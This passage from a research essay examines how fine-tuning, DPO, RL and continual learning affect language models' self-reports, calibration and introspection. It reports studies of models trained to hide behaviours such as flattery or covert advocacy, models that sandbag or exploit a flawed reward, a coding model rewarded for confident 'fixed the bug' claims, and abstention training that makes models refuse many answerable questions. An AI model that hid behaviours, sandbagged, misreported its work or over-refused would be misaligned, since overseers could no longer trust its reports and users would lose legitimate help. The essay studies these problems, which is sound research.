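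### Recovered knowledge or a habit of refusing?

The scores in that study are F1 scores, which combine the share of unanswerable questions that a model refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything scores 66.7%. One comparison method, which mixed "I don't know" examples into the HotpotQA training, came very close to this. The resulting model scored 67.05% on FalseQA, although it refused unanswerable questions only 2.3 percentage points more often than answerable ones.

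A high F1 score can therefore come from a general habit of refusing. We can check for this by calculating the refusal rates for answerable and unanswerable questions from the published F1 score and the gap between the two rates, provided that half the questions in each test are unanswerable. The table also gives an estimated AUROC for how well the model separates the two kinds of question, assuming that its tendency to refuse follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind.

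| Test and model | Refuses unanswerable questions | Refuses answerable questions | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises (FalseQA): fine-tuned | 50% | 26% | 0.67 |
| After "I don't know" training | 86% | 65% | 0.69 |
| After neuron restoration | 89% | 71% | 0.68 |
| Refusal-inducing questions (RefuNQ): fine-tuned | 20% | 3% | 0.77 |
| After "I don't know" training | 83% | 51% | 0.75 |
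| After neuron restoration | 79% | 41% | 0.77 |
| Non-existent concepts (NEC): fine-tuned | 24% | 10% | 0.66 |
| After "I don't know" training | 98% | 89% | 0.72 |
| After neuron restoration | 82% | 46% | 0.76 |

On the first two tests, both treatments made the model refuse far more often without making it noticeably better at telling which questions to refuse. It got better at this only on the test of non-existent concepts. These estimates support part of Shi and colleagues' reading, because the fine-tuned model told the questions apart about as well as the repaired one on two of the three tests. But they also show that much of the "recovered honesty" is a greater readiness to refuse. After the repair, the model refused about seven in ten of the sensible questions in FalseQA.

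Other models trained to abstain show a similar trade-off. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model before and after such training. The model correctly abstained on 35.7% of unanswerable questions before training and 89.3% after, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The original model had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions that the trained model declined.

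### A signal that the model may not use

The probes have a different problem, because FalseQA mostly doesn't test whether a model knows its own limits. A question about why the Moon is made of cheese has a false premise regardless of which model is answering. A probe that detects the false premise may be picking up a property of the question, as in the earlier experiment where a classifier given only the input words could predict labels calculated from a model's activations. The other four honesty tests also centre on questions that have no good answer or that concern things that don't exist. A test of self-knowledge should use questions whose answers some models know and this one doesn't.

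Even a real signal that a model doesn't know the answer may have little influence on what the model does. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten ordinary chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each reply, they compared the model's score for its likeliest answering word with its score for its likeliest abstaining word. The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the answering word still scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

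Nguyen and colleagues traced the problem to the order in which parts of the network act. The parts that favour answering act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Even strengthening the abstaining parts 1,000-fold did little to reduce wrong decisions to answer. But a small classifier that read the activations of both groups was right about whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own scores were.

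Ordinary chat models already carry a signal that they don't fully use, so finding such a signal after fine-tuning doesn't show that fine-tuning made the model stop expressing what it knows. To show that, researchers would have to measure how strongly the signal affects replies before and after fine-tuning.

A successful probe can also miss damage elsewhere in the model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared Gemma 3 1B with four copies, each fine-tuned on a different task. Fine-tuning seemed to barely change the activations, but closer analysis found that it consistently disrupted features unrelated to the task.

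### Was it forgetting at all?

Shi and colleagues' experiment is also a poor test of incidental forgetting, because HotpotQA pairs every question with an answer. Training on it puts supervised pressure on the model to answer, as does SFT on facts the model doesn't know. The fine-tuned model's behaviour fits this explanation well, since it still separated the questions to some extent but answered too readily.

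SFT doesn't always have this effect. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared successive versions of Tülu, a model built on Llama 3.1. The model got better at abstaining in most of the benchmark's scenarios during SFT and then DPO, but it got worse after RLVR on mathematics and instruction-following. The content of the training and what it rewards seem to matter more than whether the method is supervised.

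### How trained refusals hide detection

Concept injection is a cleaner way to test whether a model has self-knowledge it fails to state, because researchers know exactly what they added to its activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* proposes that chat models fail to report many injections because training has taught them to deny having thoughts or internal states. To test this, the researchers found the direction in Gemma3-27B's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which earlier work had linked to refusal, and removed it while the model ran.

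The model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. It both detected and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a model that separates injections from controls as well as the altered Gemma does, but detects only 10.8% of the injections, would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which is very hard to tell from zero. We would therefore expect this result if refusal training had made the model reluctant to say yes without reducing what it could detect.

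The effect also appeared in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, though it was much weaker in OLMo-3.1-32B. Removing a random direction of the same size generally didn't help. In a second experiment, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* trained the five models on about 1,000 pairs of responses, favouring the response that affirmed some counterpart to human inner states over the one that denied it. All five then detected injections better at the main test strength, and false alarms stayed near zero. Training them on an emotional writing style produced many false alarms, so the improvement didn't come from more expressive language. Lindsey saw a related effect in some older Claude models, which were reluctant to take part in these experiments. Versions trained to avoid refusals did better.

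A prompt can sometimes elicit self-knowledge that a model doesn't state by default. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation, stopped, and then asked the model about them. By default, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The document could not have revealed which conversations contained an injection, so that information must already have been present in the model. When the researchers decoded the activations into words layer by layer, the "yes" signal was strong near layer 60 of 64 and then dropped sharply.

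Lederman and Mahowald found a similar late drop in two larger models on trials where the models denied noticing anything. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection. Injections lowered this ratio on ordinary questions whose answer was no, so the signal wasn't just a general push towards "yes".

But the right prompt varies between models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when it was given the document that helped the Qwen model. A developer who tested Llama only with that prompt might wrongly conclude that it had lost the ability.

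### How preference training brings detection out

Training can also unintentionally give a model the ability to report on its internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested OLMo-3.1-32B at each published stage of its training. After pretraining and after SFT, the model often claimed to notice injections that hadn't happened. It detected some injections with almost no false alarms only after DPO.

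The researchers then trained copies of the SFT version in different ways on 5,000 response pairs from the DPO data. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

| Further training of the SFT model | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Imitating the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with half the preferences swapped at random | +0.6 |
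| DPO with every preference reversed | −21.8 |

The training data was general and covered subjects such as code, mathematics and following instructions. DPO on any one subject alone produced some accurate detection, and leaving out any one subject didn't prevent it.

The comparison between ordinary and reversed DPO is particularly relevant to continual learning. The researchers trained both copies on the same responses with the same method, but ordinary DPO improved introspection, while preferring the opposite responses harmed it. Random disturbance wouldn't explain such a large difference, so this looks like a side effect of an objective unrelated to introspection. However, they didn't ensure that both copies changed equally from the original model, and learning to prefer bad responses may disrupt a model more.

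The effect also depends on the settings. With a stronger pull towards the original model, the detection rate after DPO was no better than the false alarm rate. In Gemma3-27B, the researchers' own DPO training produced a gap of at most 4.6 points between the two rates, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished model, so other parts of Google's training must also matter.

In Gemma, the features behind the default "No" responded much more weakly to injections in the pretrained model than in the finished one. DPO therefore seems to have done more than uncover an ability hidden in the pretrained model. Post-training seems to have built part of the detection circuit, while refusal training limited the circuit's effect on the model's answers. Later training could damage that circuit, and removing the refusal direction wouldn't repair it.

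### One add-on for many models

*Introspection Adapters* tests whether models can report behaviours they don't normally mention. The researchers fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B to give each a known behaviour, then trained a single LoRA adapter to make all of them describe their behaviours. They then attached the adapter to models that had acquired other behaviours in other ways.

The hardest test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that had learned to hide behaviours such as flattering users or secretly promoting a country's interests. With the adapter, 50 of them correctly described their hidden behaviour at least once. Given ten guesses per attempt, an AI investigator identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. Another model had learned 52 behaviours that exploited a flawed reward. It described 16 of them with the adapter and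 2 without it, but never stated the aim behind them.

False reports are common, though. Two models had learned to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. With the adapter, they described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, but comparison models also did so in 15.8%. If one model in ten were sandbagging, only about 19% of these reports would come from sandbagging models. The two models also tended to describe a version of sandbagging from the adapter's training data, in which the model needs a password to perform well, rather than the version they had learned. When the researchers attached the adapter to the original Llama, many of the behaviours it reported were made up and came from the same training data.

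*Introspection Adapters* argues that the adapter brings out knowledge the models already have. The best support comes from much smaller add-ons for Qwen3-14B, where adding one fixed vector at a single layer made correct reports 2.38 times as common as with no add-on. Since the vector is the same for every model, it can't contain a description of each model's behaviour. It could still encourage guesses that are often right, and the 15.8% false-report rate shows that the full adapter encourages some guessing. But guessing can't easily explain how the full adapter identified so many different behaviours in AuditBench.

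This makes the adapter more useful for finding leads than for determining whether a model has a behaviour. The adapter also shows only that the fine-tuned model contains information about the behaviour. The model may have had no way to use that information in its reports until the adapter provided one.

### What can be recovered

Whether a developer can recover accurate self-reports depends on what went wrong.

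| What happened to the report | Retraining on some self-reports | Restoring the old reporting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Other reports should improve too | Should restore the report |
| Forgotten | Other reports should not return | Should restore the report |
| Stale | Others improve only if the model has accessible information about its new behaviour | Brings back or preserves the outdated description |

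If the model's reports are only suppressed, changing the prompt or removing one direction may be enough to restore them. If the information is gone, the developer must supply it again, from an older copy of the model or from new records of its behaviour. The second row assumes that the behaviour hasn't changed.

Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, in which models reported arbitrary preferences they had learned, comes close to the retraining test in the first column. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation between reports and choices from about 0.5 to about 0.75 for kinds of choice that the examples didn't cover. The preferences were random, so the models couldn't have inferred the remaining ones from the examples and must already have held more information than they reported. That information may have been only a stored fact about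 the preference, as may also be the case for the accurate reports that emerged late in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment.

Stale descriptions may be easier to correct soon after a behaviour changes. In two AuditBench tests, models with the adapter reported a hidden behaviour in 22% to 26% of responses if they had acquired it after the adapter was trained. If the behaviour was already present in the model used to train the adapter, the rate was 8% to 10%. Without the adapter, the rate was zero in both cases. A developer who retrained an adapter on each new version of a model might therefore find it harder to detect changes from several versions earlier.

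## What does each mechanism predict, and how could an experiment tell them apart?

Ordinary training rarely rewards self-knowledge, such as knowledge of how often the model gives in to a mistaken user, so any that a model has is usually a by-product of training for something else. This makes the usual precedents for damage to self-knowledge, overconfidence after reinforcement learning and weaker refusals after fine-tuning, imperfect guides, because both concern something that earlier training favoured. Pretraining favours calibrated probabilities, and alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends, rewards refusals.

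Later training can accidentally improve an ability that arose as a by-product, as well as damage it, because no earlier training has brought that ability close to its best. In the experiment by Naphade and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning made a model better at predicting its own first word.

By-products may also depend on accidental correlations. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that a model can report an internal signal accurately by relying on other information that correlates with it. For example, a model might state low confidence whenever a question is long, because it usually gets long questions wrong. If training then taught it to answer long questions well, its reports would become inaccurate, even though it had forgotten nothing and no reward had favoured inaccurate reports.

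Stated confidence may be a partial exception, since some developers may train it directly. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve leading models on chemistry. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8% of the time, and its average stated confidence was also 83.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 71.9% of the time but stated an average confidence of 99.7%. The test doesn't show whether Anthropic trained Claude to match its confidence to its accuracy or got this result by accident.

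### Eight observations that could separate them

The table sets out what we should expect from each mechanism when training never scores the self-reports.

| Observation | Objective pressure, including spillover | Forgetting | Stale description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of error | The same across repeat runs, and predictable from the objective | Scattered, or towards a default answer | Towards the old behaviour |
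| Changing the reward | Changes the size or direction of the error | Changes little if both rewards disturb the same weights | Matters only if it changes the behaviour |
| KL divergence | Explains little of the difference between objectives | Error grows with it, at least within one task | Error follows the change in behaviour instead |
| Training on an unrelated task | Harmful only if the task favours a habit that carries over to reports | Possibly harmful whatever the task | Harmless if the behaviour stays the same |
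| Time course | Grows while the reward keeps pushing | May come early or accelerate later | Appears when behaviour changes, and may shrink as reports catch up |
| Replaying old data | Helps little unless the old data oppose the push | Should reduce the error | Helps only if it restores the old behaviour |
| Speed of recovery | Fast if training only suppressed the report | Fast if the information survives, slow if it doesn't | Depends on access to information about the new behaviour |
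| Probe results | Often find information that the report leaves out | Find weaker or rearranged information | May find the new behaviour while the report describes the old one |

No single row is decisive. Even errors that consistently go in one direction can come from a default answer, so they are good evidence of reward pressure only if researchers predicted that direction from the training objective beforehand.

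Replay mixes old training data into the new. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined approximate replay with a penalty on KL divergence. With a weak penalty, models learned the new task as well as under standard fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much on average. With a penalty ten times as strong, they forgot almost nothing but learned slightly less. To use replay as a test, researchers would have to leave self-reports out of the old data. Otherwise they would train the reports directly, and perhaps teach the model an outdated description of itself.

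Probes need controls too. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* cites work by Ferrara in which linear probes recovered information about an injection even when the model's reports were unreliable. As controls, the paper itself compares probes with reports at successive stages of pretraining and tests randomly initialised networks. The second control matters because an injected vector may leave a readable trace even in a network that has learned nothing.

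### A worked example

Suppose a model gives in to pushback in 20% of conversations, and training raises this to 45% (these numbers are invented). The model gives in more often on law than on arithmetic, and its reports of this behaviour were accurate before training. The reward used in training favours sounding firm. The last column describes a second copy, whose behaviour changed by the same amount under a reward that favours sounding deferential.

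| | Arithmetic | Law | Average | Average under the second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour before training | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Behaviour after training | 25% | 65% | 45% | 45% |
| Up-to-date report | 25% | 65% | 45% | 45% |
| Stale report | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Report under pressure | 3% | 17% | 10% | 60% |
| Report after forgetting, with a default answer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

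Of the three faulty reports, the forgetful model's has the most accurate average, 5 points from the truth. But it is wrong by 25 points on arithmetic and 15 on law, and it no longer shows which subject the model is worse at. An experimenter who asked only for an overall rate would conclude that the model's self-knowledge was good.

A single report can also be ambiguous. An average of 20% might be a stale report, or it might be an updated report of 45% that reward pressure lowered by 25 points. Changing the reward would help separate these cases, because a stale report should stay at 20%.

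Real models' descriptions of such tendencies are mostly generic, so an experiment would do better to start with a model's confidence in its individual answers, or with a preference that researchers have taught it and that it can already report.

### Why supervised and reinforcement learning should fail differently

SFT should cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, because training on outside examples can change a model more than training on its own attempts. Reinforcement learning should push the model's confidence up more, because a reward for correctness favours certainty and the SFT loss doesn't.

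In the formula for self-report error, the pressure term grows in proportion to the distance the weights move, while the curvature term, which represents forgetting here, grows with the square of that distance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that over one unit of distance, pressure adds 3 points of error under reinforcement learning and 1 point under SFT, and forgetting adds 1 point under either.

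| Training | Distance moved | Error from pressure | Error from forgetting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| SFT | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| SFT, stopped at the same distance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

SFT does more damage overall, but less when both methods move the model equally far. An experiment that didn't control for this distance would therefore wrongly rank SFT as the more damaging objective.

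There is good evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, although their training objectives might suggest the opposite. *Retaining by Doing* explains that SFT minimises forward KL divergence, which makes a model cover everything in the examples. Reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL divergence, which lets a model concentrate on a few good answers and so might make it abandon old abilities faster. In a simplified simulation, SFT could forget less when the model's starting distribution had a single peak, but reinforcement learning retained more when there were several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model.

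The evidence about confidence is weaker. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data with three methods and averaged the results over seven benchmarks. They measured confidence using output probabilities, including the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
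| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degraded the model's confidence, but GRPO slightly lowered the calibration error (ECE) and left the AUROC flat. The drop in AUROC after DPO comes entirely from one benchmark of school mathematics problems, on which the model made few mistakes. Without that benchmark, the average AUROC is 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after. SFT's large advantage is real, but the training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. The comparison therefore shows which objective teaches confidence best, but it doesn't show which does less harm to untrained self-reports.

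*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar contrast. GRPO gave about 3% better accuracy than SFT, but most of its confidence values stayed close to 1, as in the original model. In both studies, reinforcement learning mostly failed to correct existing overconfidence.

### An experiment to separate the mechanisms

Researchers could extend the counterfactual test described earlier by training many copies of one model with the same prompts and algorithm but several different rewards. Before training, they would write down how each reward should affect the model's confidence if reward pressure affects its self-reports.

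| Reward | Predicted effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | Up |
| Correct answers that also consider an alternative | Down |
| Responses that begin with a letter from A to M | None |
| Random | None |

Keeping the algorithm the same matters because its details can create pressure. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict the probabilities of random outcomes. GRPO produced an expected calibration error of 0.24, while two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced less than 0.01. GRPO also produced well-calibrated models without the step that divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation.

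A short calculation suggests how dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO could make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, the model states 80%, and the reward is minus the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Raising the stated probability by a small amount δ increases the reward by about 0.4δ if the event happens and reduces it by about 1.6δ if it doesn't. The average effect is 0.8 × 0.4δ − 0.2 × 1.6δ = 0, so the model should stay at 80%. But if GRPO compares several predictions for the same outcome, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards makes the gain and the loss equally large. The average push is then towards higher confidence, in proportion to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

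The random reward shows how much drift comes from noise alone, but its pushes mostly cancel, so it moves a model slowly. Even if each random push were five times as large as a steady one, a model would need 10,000 random updates to go as far in one direction as 500 steady updates would take it. The A-to-M reward pushes consistently but has nothing to do with confidence, so researchers can use it to move one copy of the model as far as the other copies.

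Experimenters should save checkpoints throughout training and compare copies with the same KL divergence on a fixed set of ordinary prompts. They shouldn't match copies on the self-report questions, because that would remove the effect they want to measure. They should report divergence on those questions as one of the results.

Another useful copy would learn by SFT from the answers of a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that such a copy matched the original's balance between learning and forgetting. If the copy's self-reports went wrong in the same way as the original's, the damage would come from the answers the original had learned to give, not from reinforcement learning itself.

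To test for stale descriptions, researchers should also train half of the copies on conversations in which the assistant gives in to pushback. These conversations would contain no statements about the model. In the other half, researchers would check that the tendency to give in had not changed, so that a change in behaviour could not explain errors in the copies' reports about it.

At every checkpoint, researchers would measure the behaviour again and ask for reports in separate conversations. With results for many subjects, researchers could then fit

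r′ = α + β₁b + β₂b′ + β₃g,

where r′ is the new report for each subject, b the old behaviour, b′ the new behaviour and g the average behaviour of other models, the baseline that Blandfort and Pawar used. A large β₁ means that the report still describes the old model, and a large β₂ means that it is up to date. A large β₃ means that it mostly describes a typical assistant. If the model has forgotten and gives a default answer, all three are near zero. Pressure should change α, or the slopes, in a way that depends on the reward. The method works only if behaviour changes by different amounts in different subjects, since otherwise b and b′ carry almost the same information.

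Each reward also needs several runs. Suppose the average report has a standard deviation of 4 points across repeat runs. With five runs per reward, the standard error of the difference between two rewards is 4√(2/5), or about 2.5 points. The experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more.

### A partial test: less forgetting, but poorer calibration

One existing study nearly removed forgetting on general benchmarks and then measured stated confidence. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, introduced a method called FINCH, which changes the size of each SFT step. They prove that the forgetting in one step is at most

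C₁η√L + C₂η²L,

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch of examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. FINCH keeps the main term steady by making η proportional to 1/√L. When the loss is 4, the learning rate is half what it is when the loss is 1. The examples and the loss function stay the same.

With an ordinary schedule, this bound is highest early in training, when the loss is large. Springer and colleagues' geometric account predicts damage that starts slowly and then accelerates. The two are compatible because the bound only limits how fast forgetting can happen. Together, though, they make the timing of the damage a poor test for forgetting.

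Prashant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on each of three tasks: recalling facts about invented authors, answering chemistry questions and following instructions in Galician. Across the six runs, general benchmark scores fell by a total of 61.9 points with ordinary SFT and 3.9 with FINCH, a 93% smaller drop. For Qwen only, they also measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. The table gives changes in points from the original Qwen, with SFT first and FINCH second. A rise in the Brier score means worse confidence reports.

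| New task | General benchmarks | TruthfulQA accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | −9.6, +0.1 | −13.9, −2.6 | +14.7, +9.1 |
| Chemistry | −10.9, −1.6 | −5.9, +0.2 | +1.4, +2.6 |
| Galician | −14.3, −2.4 | −7.8, −4.0 | +6.2, +3.3 |

For Qwen, FINCH removed 89% of the loss on general benchmarks but only 33% of the total rise in the Brier score. After chemistry, its Brier score was worse than with ordinary SFT. (The Galician figures may contain an error, because ordinary SFT and another method have identical results on all three reliability tests.)

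The Brier score also rises when a model gets more questions wrong, so it can't establish that FINCH removed the forgetting and that the rest is objective pressure. If a model always states the same confidence c, losing x points of accuracy raises its Brier score by (2c − 1)x points. With confidence close to 100%, the 13.9-point loss after ordinary SFT on the invented authors would explain about 13.9 of the 14.7 points. The model's stated confidence might hardly have changed while its answers got worse, which would make that confidence stale.

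With FINCH, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, so the same calculation leaves at least 6.5 of the 9.1 points unexplained. FINCH's better Brier score may therefore come from preserving the model's answers rather than its knowledge of when they are wrong. This estimate is rough because confidence varies between questions and the accuracy and confidence tests used different prompts.

Pressure could plausibly explain some of the remaining damage. The model couldn't have known facts about invented authors, and SFT trained it to state them without hedging. FINCH kept that objective and learned the facts about as well (83.3% accuracy, against 83.5% for ordinary SFT), so any push towards assertion would have remained. But general benchmarks are only a proxy for self-knowledge, which FINCH may have protected less well than general abilities. The study shows that a method can preserve general abilities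 without preserving calibration. To identify the cause of the remaining damage, researchers could repeat the training with facts the model already knew, at the same KL divergence.

### What continual-learning systems actually train on

Systems from 2025 and 2026 learn from several kinds of signal, and the premise that self-reports go unrewarded fits some better than others.

| Training signal | Does the premise hold? | Mechanism likely to dominate |
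|---|---|---|
| Checked correctness | Yes, for reports that someone elicits separately | Spillover within one task, and forgetting over many |
| User approval | Only outside the conversations that users judge | Objective pressure, plus stale descriptions as versions change |
| Imitation | Yes, unless the examples contain hedges or self-descriptions | Forgetting, plus pressure when the examples state facts the model doesn't know |
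| Self-distillation | Only if the training text contains no self-reports | Pressure towards certainty |

A reward for checked correctness can directly affect the doubts a model expresses before it answers. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". GRPO slightly increased their number in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but reduced it in Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode. Spillover from this reward may therefore be modest and vary between models, while small losses from forgetting add up over a long series of tasks.

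A deployed system often gets only one attempt at each real task. *CLaaS* (2026) stores these attempts in a buffer and updates the model's weights from them. Reusing past tasks may help a model remember those tasks, but it wouldn't necessarily protect self-reports, which appear in the buffer only if users ask for them.

User approval fits the premise less well. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. A user's satisfaction can depend on how the model describes its work, so if a confident "I've fixed the bug" prevents a complaint, the model is rewarded for saying so whether or not it is true.

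Reward pressure can also push a model towards expressing doubt. At one point, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Anyone who took those questions for real doubt would have overestimated the model's uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Cursor had earlier trained its code-completion model, Tab, on user feedback, with 1.5 to 2 hours between versions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Staying silent is an implicit report of low confidence, so user approval can train this kind of self-knowledge directly.

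A model updated every five hours could change more than 30 times in a week, so a description that was accurate on Monday might be out of date by Friday. Cursor already tests each new version before release, and a developer could add self-report questions to such tests.

Feedback can also come in words. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) extracts lessons from a deployed model's experience and trains them into its weights. It uses descriptions of outcomes and errors instead of numerical rewards. A lesson such as "you often misread dates" would train a self-description directly and might make it more accurate, whereas "check the date format first" does not train self-reports.

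With imitation, forgetting is the main risk, because the examples may be very different from anything the model would have written. Self-distillation is meant to avoid this. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one copy of a model as the teacher and give it an expert's worked example as a guide. The student sees only the question, writes its own response, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. On a tool-use task, the original model solved 42% of the problems and the teacher solved all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A model trained this way learned three skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones.

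*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a related method, SDPO, balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO. But a model that learns from its own responses can still lose old abilities. *iSDFT* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which self-distillation increased forgetting during continual training.

Self-distillation also pushes a model to express less uncertainty, without any explicit reward, because the teacher writes its responses with the answer in view. On 100 mathematics problems, Kim and colleagues found that a model used an average of 182.5 uncertainty words per response without the solution and 8.8 with it. Most of the difference came from shorter responses, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell from about 14 to 5. Fine-tuning the model on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view trained it to write with the same certainty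 when it had no solution, and its score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning on correct responses written without the solution lowered the score only to 51.0%.

The premise fails altogether when the training text includes a confidence figure, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. In their tool-use prompts, the worked example that the teacher saw ended with a confidence of 1.0. Average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, which covered two models, two tasks and two methods of self-distillation. Accuracy rose by more than confidence each time, so the gap between them shrank, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse.

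In a continual-learning experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry and then on tool use. It then got 64.7% of the tool-use problems right, the same as before any training, but its average confidence had risen from 0.971 to 0.999. The share of pairs in which it gave the right answer strictly higher confidence than the wrong one fell from about 40% to zero. Zhang and colleagues call this "calibration forgetting", but the model had just practised tool use, so it is unlikely that an older skill had faded. When they trained the model to match its own success rate over several attempts instead of the teacher's confidence, the share of pairs it ranked correctly rose to 51%. Pressure from the original training target explains this better than forgetting does, although the other model they tested, Olmo-3-7B, showed no such collapse.

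Some systems learn without changing any weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent keeps a memory of past tasks and learns from a one-bit verdict on whether each task ended correctly. Its weights stay fixed, so training can't erode its self-knowledge. Its self-description can still become outdated if the memory changes its behavior and someone then asks a copy that can't read the memory to describe that behavior.
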